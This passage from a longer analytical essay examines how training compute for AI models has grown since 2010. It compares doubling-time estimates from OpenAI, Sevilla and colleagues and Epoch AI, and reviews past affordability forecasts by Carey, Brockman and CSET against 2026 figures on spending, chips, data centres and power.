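| Regular-scale systems, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale systems, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

They call the corresponding periods the Pre Deep Learning Era, the Deep Learning Era and the Large-Scale Era. (Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers.) The third era is unusual because the second trend continues through it for ordinary systems. By their account, a few companies began training models with far more compute than everyone else in late 2015, starting with the first version of AlphaGo.

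They found a doubling time of 5.7 months for the years since 2012, much longer than OpenAI's 3.4, and wrote an appendix to explain the difference. The appendix splits their data at AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero published in December 2017, near the end of the period OpenAI studied. The number of models is in brackets.

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
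| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months (31) | 4.5 months (24) | 3.0 months (7) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months (62) | 4.2 months (47) | 8.7 months (15) |
| The whole period | 5.7 months (93) | 5.7 months (72) | 10.7 months (19) |

(The large-scale column starts in late 2015.)

The first row shows that OpenAI's small, hand-picked sample was not the problem. With twice as many systems and different selection rules, the doubling time over the same years is 3.7 months, and the 95% range of 2.8 to 6.2 includes OpenAI's 3.4.

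The last row looks like a mistake. It gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for the whole period, but compute doubled every 3.7 months in the first half and every 4.5 months in the second, so you would expect a figure between those two.

A single line fitted to all the points is flatter than either of the two lines fitted to separate periods, because those two lines do not meet. The first rises from 10^16 FLOP to 10^21 at the end of 2017. The second starts at the same date from 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower, and rises to 10^23. The single line averages over that drop, so it starts at 8 × 10^16, above the start of the first line, and ends at 7 × 10^22, just below the end of the second.

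The trend line drops twentyfold at December 2017 because the mix of models changed, not because anyone's training runs shrank by that much. Seven of the 31 systems in the first half were in the large-scale group, all from the last two years or so of that half, and they pulled up the end of its line. The second half began with many ordinary systems. Because of this purely statistical effect, a doubling time for a long period can't be read as an average of what happened within it.

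Sevilla and colleagues considered whether there was one trend that slowed a little after 2017 or two trends that OpenAI had mixed together. They favoured the second reading, partly because a single trend had failed to predict what came after 2017.

Their own table only partly supports this. If mixing the groups were the whole problem, separating them should make the doubling times agree. In OpenAI's period, separating them raises the doubling time only from 3.7 to 4.5 months, less than halfway to 5.7. The regular-scale systems also show the same oddity as the full set, with doubling times of 4.5 and 4.2 months in the two halves but 5.7 months overall. The line fitted to them still drops at the end of 2017, by a factor of five instead of twenty.

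### Is there really a large-scale group?

Sevilla and colleagues reported that they first picked out the systems that looked unusually large on the chart, then found a numerical rule that reproduced their choice. Under this rule, a system counts as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published at about the same time. They wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction" and listed more than a dozen systems, including T5-3B, DALL-E and OpenAI Five, that could reasonably go in either group.

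They checked the rule by lowering the threshold to 0.6 and then to 0.54. The large-scale doubling time went from 10.3 to 11.6 months and the regular-scale one from 6.0 to 6.7 months, changes they considered small. The doubling times therefore depend little on the exact threshold, but this doesn't show that the data forms two distinct groups, since a threshold can divide any set of points.

The threshold would produce about the same gap between the groups even if there were no second trend. Suppose the logarithms of compute in any given period follow one bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 orders of magnitude, roughly the scatter implied by the fit for 2016 to 2022. Then 22% of systems would lie above the threshold, and they would typically have used about 170 times as much compute as the rest. In the real data, 19 of 79 systems (24%) are above it. The fitted line for these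 systems starts about a thousand times higher than the line for the rest and ends about 30 times higher, with an average gap of around 200 times.

The remaining difference, in growth rates, has not held up. If training compute keeps doubling every six months for regular-scale systems and every ten or eleven months for large-scale ones, the regular-scale systems will catch up in about 2027, which contradicts the definition of the large-scale group as exceptional. The large-scale trend also failed as a forecast. Extended to March 2023, it gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which was released that month. By July 2025, the trend is about 35 times below Grok 4. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise, and it seems that much of it was.

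Late 2015 is therefore a poor place to divide the history of compute for making predictions, even though AlphaGo was an extraordinary project and some companies became willing to spend far more on a single system.

### Epoch AI's 2024 update

Sevilla returned to the question at Epoch AI in 2024, with Edu Roldán. By May of that year Epoch AI's database had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. This time Epoch AI defined frontier models as those among the ten largest at their release, a simpler rule than the standard-deviation one. The main results, with 90% ranges and the equivalent doubling times, were these:

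| Models | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Frontier, recent | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4 to 12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1 to 7.3) | 5.2 months |

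Epoch AI summed this up as growth of four to five times a year, and recommended that figure as a starting point for forecasts.

The estimated growth rate depends on how "frontier" is defined. On the new data, the 2022 definition of a large-scale model gives growth of 3.7 times a year, while the new top-ten definition gives 5.3, and the ranges around the two estimates are far from overlapping. The choice of ten makes little difference, since any cutoff from the top five to the top twenty gives between 5.15 and 5.44.

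In 2017 language models used little training compute compared with the largest systems in other areas. The compute used for the largest language models then grew faster than the frontier until it caught up around the time of GPT-3, after which growth slowed to about five times a year. The rate of 9.5 times a year for language models covers both periods. OpenAI's main GPT models show growth of 10.9 times a year, but that estimate is based on only five models and has a 90% range of 4 to 63. A chart that starts at GPT-1 includes this catching up as well as the growth of the frontier.

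Epoch AI also tested for breaks formally. It fitted four kinds of curve to each set of models:

- a single straight line
- a line with a bend, so that the growth rate changes at some date
- two separate lines with a jump between them
- a curve that accelerates all the way

A more flexible curve always fits the points at least as well, so the comparison has to penalise flexibility. The main measure was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines the size of the errors with a penalty for each extra number in the formula. A lower BIC is better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of more than ten as very strong evidence for the curve with the lower score.

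For notable models, a trend line with a bend scored 6 points worse than a plain line, and one with a jump scored 9 points worse. Epoch AI could not rule out either a constant growth rate or some acceleration. For frontier models, the bend beat the plain line by 38 points and the jump beat it by 44, and both beat it in every bootstrap sample. Training compute for the largest models therefore grew faster before about 2018 than after, while notable models as a whole show no such change.

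Epoch AI offered one possible reason for the slowdown, though it was not confident in it. Early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly by using more of that hardware. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed.

Epoch AI checked the four-to-five-times figure by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of four times a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, and five times gives 3 × 10^25. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. This is a weak test, because the rates came partly from data that included GPT-4, and the estimate for GPT-4 could be off by a factor of 31. Using only models from before GPT-3, compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models, which gives a range of about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March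 2023. That range still includes the GPT-4 estimate, but its upper end is nearly ten times its lower end.

A model released after the update is a better test. Extending the same projection to July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, gives between 4 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 is estimated to have used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within that range but near the bottom.

### How AlphaGo bends the line

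Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, two 2017 versions of AlphaGo, from its estimate that frontier training compute has recently grown 4.2 times a year. It did so because, unlike most modern systems, they used most of their compute to play games that generated training data. Including them changes the estimate by an amount that depends on the kind of break the fit allows. The table shows the yearly growth in frontier models' training compute since the break, which falls in 2018 in all four cases.

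| | One line with a bend | Two lines with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master and Zero included | 3.3× | 4.4× |
| AlphaGo Master and Zero excluded | 4.2× | 4.8× |

Over five years, compute that grows 3.3 times a year increases about 400-fold, while compute that grows 4.8 times a year increases about 2,500-fold. Choosing between two defensible ways to treat two Go programs therefore changes a five-year forecast by a factor of six.

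The slope formula explains the pattern. In 2018 the two programs were at the right-hand end of charts of training compute, where they made growth look faster. In a fit that starts around 2016 or 2018, they are near the left-hand end and make growth look slower. If the fit allows a jump, the line after the break no longer has to start at their level of compute, so they influence it less.

Sevilla and colleagues had met the same problem with record-setting models, meaning those that used more compute than any earlier system. For 2016 to 2022, their table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with the two programs and 7.5 without. (Their text gives a year with the programs, which does not match the table.) The change in uncertainty matters more. With the programs included, the 95% range for the doubling time is 2.3 to 19.3 months, so the data barely constrain the rate. Removing them also raises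 the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because later systems no longer have to exceed AlphaGo Zero's compute to count. Sevilla and colleagues advised against fitting trends to records at all, since a few outliers are likely to dominate them.

AlphaGo Zero's training compute is also uncertain. OpenAI's figure is equivalent to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's more recent table of models gives 6.5 × 10^20, about 250 times less, probably because it counts less of the work as training. The lower figure seems to include only the compute used to adjust the network's parameters, and not the compute used to play the program's games against itself. Choosing each move in those games meant running the network many times (about 800 for AlphaZero). With the lower figure, the doubling time calculated from AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero alone is 5.9 months instead of 3.3.

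The fast early growth in the 2018 analysis does not depend on AlphaGo. From AlexNet to Google's translation system in September 2016, training compute rose by a factor of nearly 14,000 in four years, doubling every 3.5 months. If OpenAI's estimate for the translation system is three times too high, the doubling time becomes 4.0 months, which is still much faster than any growth in frontier training compute sustained since 2018.

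### The eras compared

The various schemes divide the same history in different places, partly because they are dividing different things.

| Scheme | Dividing dates | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 analysis, four phases | 2012, 2014, 2016 | How many chips researchers could use on one model |
| The 2019 addendum, two eras | 2012 | The growth rate |
| Sevilla and colleagues, three eras | 2010 and late 2015 | The growth rate, then the appearance of a second group |
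| Epoch AI's 2024 update | about 2018, frontier only | The growth rate |

The four phases in the 2018 analysis describe changes in hardware and methods. Amodei and Hernandez drew one trend line through all the systems from 2012 on, so they weren't claiming that the growth rate changed within that period. Later data therefore can't confirm or refute the phases as breaks in the trend.

The change around 2010 to 2012 is the best supported, because compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before it and every four to nine months after it, and these ranges don't overlap. The exact date is a convention. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.6 months starting from 2010 and 5.7 months starting from 2012, with no sudden jump in either year. They preferred 2010 because AlexNet was less pioneering than people often suppose. Researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs since at least 2006,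 and by 2010 some networks were about as deep as AlexNet and were winning on standard tests. Epoch AI also raised the possibility that growth sped up gradually over decades, but left it for later work.

The slowdown at the frontier around 2018 is probably real too. It still appears without the AlphaGo programs (a line with a bend still fits better than a straight one, by 21 points), and whether the frontier is defined as the top five, the top twenty or anything in between. Its date is less certain, ranging from October 2016 to August 2019 when AlphaGo is excluded.

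Splitting the data by field adds little. For 2009 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found doubling times of 6.0 months in vision and 4.8 months in language, with overlapping ranges. The estimate for games was 4.5 months, but its 95% range includes both very slow growth and decline. Games was the only field where they found no consistent trend, and it also supplied the data point that most influenced the slope of the 2018 chart.

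### The latest rate and the largest runs

The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026. Compute in the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold in that time. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary gives a 90% range of four to six times a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6.0 months.

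Epoch AI fitted a trend to 428 notable models of every kind since 2010 and found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.7 a year, with a range of 4.3 to 5.2, though the headline figure on the same page is 4.4. Publication date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The other 40% is the difference between large and small models of the same period, so the estimated growth rate depends on which models are sampled, even when there are hundreds.

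The table shows some of the models that held the record after GPT-3, using Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8× in 23 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8× in 11 months |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4× in 9 months |
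| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7× in 14 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.4× in 5 months |

The record for training compute rises in jumps, so a sudden sevenfold rise or a year without a new record is weak evidence that the growth rate has changed.

As of September 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, draws on figures published by the New York Times in October 2026 to put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at just under 10^27 FLOP, about twice that of Grok 4. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

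In the same figures, the choice of starting point can make growth look faster. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10^19 operations in 2018, so compute rose about 50 million times in the eight years to GPT-6 Astra. That is a doubling every 3.8 months, almost the rate in the 2018 analysis. But GPT-1 used far less compute than the largest systems of its day. Measured from GPT-3, which was close to the frontier, the doubling time is between 5.8 and 6.6 months, depending on when in 2026 you place GPT-6 Astra.

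That is slower than Epoch AI's 5.2 months. If training compute had grown fivefold in the year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. If no run larger than GPT-6 Astra's exists, the frontier has fallen somewhat below the trend. One model is not enough to establish that, for the reason just given, but there is other evidence. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that the large companies were using much of their compute to test better training methods before committing to long pretraining runs.

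*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post of 5 December, reports that Anthropic had just disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and in many cases considerably less. In Epoch AI's data, the first model to pass that level was Grok 3, in February 2025. The disclosure doesn't cover every 2026 model, so Anthropic's largest may have used more. Still, at least one leading developer was releasing models in 2026 that used well below the compute of the largest runs of the year before. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 now looks high unless other developers make up the difference.

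Even Anthropic gave only an upper limit for most of its models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that developers already know how much compute they used for every model and could release the figures immediately. Until they do, "largest known run" means the largest that outsiders have estimated, and a bigger one could have finished months ago.

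## What drives the growth and how long it can last

Developers increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips and running them longer. Each has its own limit, so how long the growth can last depends on how much each one contributes.

### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential trend to each factor, using models released from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest at the time. Because the factors multiply, it measured each one's share of the growth by the logarithm of its yearly rate.

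| Factor | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | about 33% |
| Rated speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | about 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute, because some models lack figures for one or more factors. Among models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year, close to the direct measurement. Each factor's share of the growth is less certain than the total. If you count only the five largest models, the number of chips accounts for nearly half the growth.

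Utilisation also seems to have risen by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out. Rising utilisation could not add much for long anyway, because a run that already gets half the rated speed out of its chips can at most double that speed.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of the machines themselves, is consistent with this split. It found that the number of chips in the leading machines and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year, so the machines' performance grew about 2.5 times a year. Training compute grew four to five times a year over roughly the same period. Longer training runs account for most of the difference.

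Developers can't keep lengthening training runs for much longer. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and it expects this growth to stop when runs reach about nine months. That is because a developer who starts a run early commits to the chips and methods available at the time, while a rival who starts later gets better ones.

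A little calculus gives the best length. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed release date, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* a year. A run of *L* years must start *L* years before the release, so its value is proportional to

*L* × e^(−*gL*)

The first factor is the extra time, and the second is the improvement the developer misses by starting early. Their product is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that better methods make each operation three times as effective each year, and that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. Together these give about a fourfold improvement each year, so *g* is ln 4.05, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

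Most of the uncertainty about the maximum useful length of a training run comes from how fast methods improve, which Epoch AI estimates at a factor of two to six a year. That range gives a limit of between 6 and 14 months. On current trends, runs reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached it already. The limit is also less strict than these figures suggest, because a developer that can add new chips partway through a run loses less by starting early.

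If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, yearly growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and the doubling time rises from 5.2 to 6.5 months. To keep up the old rate, developers would have to spend more money to add chips faster.

### How much of the growth is spending

Growth in the cost of a run is growth in compute divided by growth in the compute a dollar buys. According to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models grows 5 times a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. So costs should rise by

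5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4 times a year

That is close to the growth of 3.5 times a year that Epoch AI reports for training costs. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending and a quarter from cheaper computation. A faster chip lowers the cost of computation only if its price rises proportionally less than its speed.

People doubted from the start that the 2018 trend could last, for the same reason. If compute doubles every 3.4 months while prices fall at roughly their usual pace, costs rise almost as fast as compute and exceed any budget within a few years.

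### Carey's affordability sum

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post published by AI Impacts in July 2018, two months after OpenAI's analysis, Ryan Carey calculated how many years the growth could last. He used only a starting cost, a growth rate and a maximum budget.

Carey started from an estimate of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before the final run. DeepMind had said the hardware cost up to $35 million, but it also used that hardware for other projects. The final run alone would also have cost $35 million at the price Google charged the public for TPUs, but Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that.

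He assumed that the US government might spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment. The Manhattan Project took about the same share of GDP, and the Apollo programme took half as much. He assumed that a private company might spend at most $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google.

Carey concluded that an experiment growing on trend would reach $200 billion in five to six years. There is a small mistake in the sum. With compute doubling every 3.5 months, a tenfold rise takes 0.969 years, which makes 1.032 tenfold rises a year. His formula needs the second number, but his footnote uses the first. Here is the corrected version, for prices that fall tenfold every 12 years (the recent rate when Carey wrote) or every 4 years (the long-run rate):

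| | Slow price fall | Fast price fall |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute, orders of magnitude a year | 1.032 | 1.032 |
| Fall in price, orders of magnitude a year | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| Growth in cost, orders of magnitude a year | 0.949 | 0.782 |
| Years from $10 million to $20 billion | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Years from $10 million to $200 billion | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Carey's figure for $200 billion | 4.9 | 6.0 |

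The correction shortens the answer by about five months but doesn't change the argument. The two numbers are reciprocals and both are close to 1, so swapping them had little effect.

The conclusion also holds under much larger errors than this one. If the starting cost or the maximum budget is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only 1.1 to 1.3 years. Carey also considered new hardware that would make computation a thousand times cheaper, on top of the usual price fall, but this would extend the trend by only another three to four years. He presented all these dates as upper bounds and said the trend could stop sooner.

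### Brockman's five years

Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told Congress something quite different two weeks earlier. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 26 June 2018, he described the doubling every three and a half months and said "we expect this to continue for the next five years" using only proven hardware. He compared the growth to a phone battery whose life goes from one day to 800 years, and then to 100 million years five years later. The second step is an increase of about 125,000 times, so he seems to have meant that growth would continue at the full rate, not just that it would continue.

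Brockman was more careful in his written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, which says that OpenAI expects the trend to continue but gives no date. Its five-year claim is only that current technology allows "substantial increases in compute each year". He cited as evidence that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups designing AI hardware, and that researchers were learning to use many machines at once.

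Neither version mentions cost. Carey called the spoken forecast bold because he estimated that private companies would drop out before the five years were up and that a government could manage at most one more year. On the corrected figures, five more years of the trend would have ended with an experiment costing between $80 billion and $560 billion. Cheaper chips from 45 start-ups could have lowered that cost, but they would have needed to be hundreds of times cheaper for a company like the OpenAI of 2018 to afford the experiment.

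### The CSET projection

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022) made the fullest case that the trend had to end, in a CSET brief also called *AI and Compute*. They estimated the trend's cost from Google's cloud prices. One petaflop/s-day cost about $450 if a TPU ran at its advertised top speed. Training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million at that rate, but they thought $4.6 million was more realistic because the lower figure assumes low prices and full utilisation.

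They then estimated what training runs would cost if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. At the end of 2021, a run on that trend would need just over one million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. The cost would match that of the National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) by October 2022 and the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023. By October 2024 it would pass the Apollo programme's spending in its peak year, which as a share of GDP would equal about $450 billion today. In June 2026 it would pass the GDP of the United States.

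An obvious objection is that computing gets cheaper. Lohn and Musser tested this, and it makes surprisingly little difference:

| Compute per dollar | Cost of the largest run doubles every | Cost passes US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3.4 months | June 2026 |
| Doubles every 4 years | 3.7 months | November 2026 |
| Doubles every 2 years | 4.0 months | May 2027 |
| Doubles every year | 4.7 months | before 2030 |

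The middle column uses the same subtraction as Carey's calculation. A 3.4-month doubling time is 3.5 doublings a year, and a price that halves every two years offsets only half a doubling a year.

They thought prices might not fall at all. Cloud prices for GPUs had been flat for years, and at full precision Nvidia's 2020 chip offered only 5% more computation per dollar than its 2017 one. Most of the progress had come from using less precise numbers, and precision can be reduced only so far before the models get worse. A shortage of chips could even push prices up.

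The shortage of chips was their second limit. They estimated from industry sales figures that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year, and assumed each lasted three years. If the growth in training compute stayed on trend, by the end of 2025 training a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If there were actually ten times as many chips, this would happen a year later.

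The remaining limit was the difficulty of very large training runs. The biggest models no longer fit on one chip, so developers have to split each copy across hundreds of chips, and the traffic between chips can slow training. Lohn and Musser called this "arguably the main impediment" to making models bigger, and reported that some experts doubted developers could split transformers across many more chips than they already did.

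They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, if it hadn't already. They had some evidence that it had. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date, and Nvidia's plan for a trillion-parameter model was about a year behind. (This sits awkwardly with their introduction, which describes the 3.4-month doubling as "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3.)

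Lohn and Musser also argued that further progress would require "a partial re-orientation away from the dominant strategy of the past decade", which was to increase compute. They expected researchers to rely more on efficient algorithms and on systems built for particular tasks, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold. This forecast could be wrong even if the first was right.

### What happened

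Compute for the largest training runs no longer doubles every 3.4 months. Extending that trend from CSET's figure of one million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021 gives about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP in July 2025, about 900 times the estimate for Grok 4. Extending it from AlexNet instead gives 40,000 times the estimate, because CSET's line is about 40 times lower throughout.

Later models are still far below CSET's line. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, guesses that one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train. By the middle of 2026, CSET's line had reached about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, some 4,000 times higher.

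Brockman's spoken forecast was therefore far too high. He had implied that the largest training run would grow more than 100,000-fold in five years, but it grew only about 130-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, which held the record when the period ended in June 2023. His written forecast was more accurate, since compute did increase substantially over the five years, though hardly "each year". The record less than doubled between late 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020.

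Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it didn't end for the reason he gave. It broke around 2018, when the largest runs cost millions of dollars rather than billions. GPT-3 fell below the trend at a cost of perhaps $5 million, and many companies could have paid several times that. His calculation gives the latest date at which the trend could end, but is little help in predicting when it would. Epoch AI's tentative explanation, that researchers had used up the spare capacity in existing hardware, fits the timing better.

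Lohn and Musser were right about the 3.4-month rate too, and their estimate of the chip supply was very close. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s. Running for three years at a third of their rated peak speed, these would perform about 1.3 × 10^30 operations. CSET's trend line reaches 1.5 × 10^30 in December 2025. A model on that trend would therefore have needed about every AI chip in the world for three years, and most of those chips were too new to have run that long.

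They were wrong about how soon very large runs would become too hard to manage. They had estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would require 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost more than $2 billion. Under their assumptions about GPU speed, that is about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's training compute passed that total three and a half years later. Its developer need not have trained a model with anywhere near 100 trillion parameters, but it did have to coordinate a run that used that much compute.

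The least accurate forecast was that AI would have to shift away from adding compute. The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold in the five years after GPT-3. Lohn and Musser suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products. GPT-4 came out 14 months after their brief and was trained with about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

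However, they predicted only a partial move away from compute, and they expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly. Transformer reported that laboratories have also turned much of their compute to the search for better training methods, which changes how they use compute without moving them away from it.

The mistake was to infer too much from the end of an extreme trend. A quantity that doubles every 5.2 months falls far below the old trend of doubling every 3.4 months within a few years, but it still grows about 3,000-fold in five years. Showing that the faster rate is unaffordable doesn't show that the slower one is, or that progress must come from other sources.

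### Money in 2026

Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified again in May 2026, this time in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026), he said OpenAI's spending on computing had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026. That is a more than 1,600-fold increase in nine years. The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026) cites a Reuters source who put the company's spending target through 2030 at about $600 billion.

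Anthropic is growing faster from a lower base. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These totals cover much more than training runs, as do the estimates of each company's chips. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training all its models in 2025.

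Carey thought the US could spend at most 1% of its GDP on one experiment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. This exceeds Carey's ceiling, but the total covers many companies and uses.

Observers disagree about whether the money is about to run out. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $38 billion up front, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the figure as high as $50 billion. The Information, introducing a panel of cloud executives, described capital as the main bottleneck. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then need savings, borrowing or new investors to cover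 the difference.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic's suppliers and lenders paid for its expansion, and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since lent $34.5 billion for TPUs that Anthropic will lease, and about $15.2 billion to build five data centres for it.

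That seems right for the near term, but most of the lenders were relying on more than Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, and Google guarantees part of the rent on the data centres. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which is also repaid last. The arrangement can grow only as far as investors trust Broadcom and Google to absorb the losses, and OpenAI's reported target is twelve times as large.

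### Chips, buildings and power

Chips have been scarce throughout 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year, as Lohn and Musser had warned could happen. Output has still been rising quickly. Epoch AI found that between the second and third quarters, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the TPUs it shipped, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

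According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the limits on AI chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processor itself. That memory now makes up 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

Data centres take longer to add than chips. Building one that draws a gigawatt takes about two years, so companies have already decided on most of the capacity they will have in 2028. The largest known site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Known plans imply slower growth from now on, with a doubling about every 11 months, because Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. The record would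 grow faster if someone builds a larger site that Epoch AI has not found.

Electricity is scarce too. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) quotes the head of a cloud company, who told the Wall Street Journal in April that buyers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. More efficient chips help by doing more computation with the same power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI's electrical capacity grew about tenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing power grew about 17-fold.

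None of this explains why the largest known training runs have stayed near 10^27 FLOP. At a third of its top rated speed, Colossus 2 could perform about 8 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, roughly 15 times the total used to train Grok 4. SpaceX shares the site with other companies, and coordinating the whole site on one run would be difficult. Still, the hardware for a much larger run exists, and the companies that control it are using it for other things for now.

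Over a longer period, the supply of computing does limit training, because it grows more slowly than training compute has grown. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates, including its figure for total capacity.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
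| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |

If the combined computing power of the chips sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually, growth in total computing power will eventually slow to the same rate. Total computing power was growing about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

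Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips only if runs get longer or if the leading developers take a larger share of the world's chips. Runs are close to their maximum length. The developers can still increase their share, since OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But if they quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, their combined share will reach about 80% within five years.

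After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. Epoch AI writes on its dashboard that current trends "appear set to continue through 2030", but is more doubtful in its May newsletter. There it expects global spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and argues that spending would then have to more than double every year to keep up fourfold growth.

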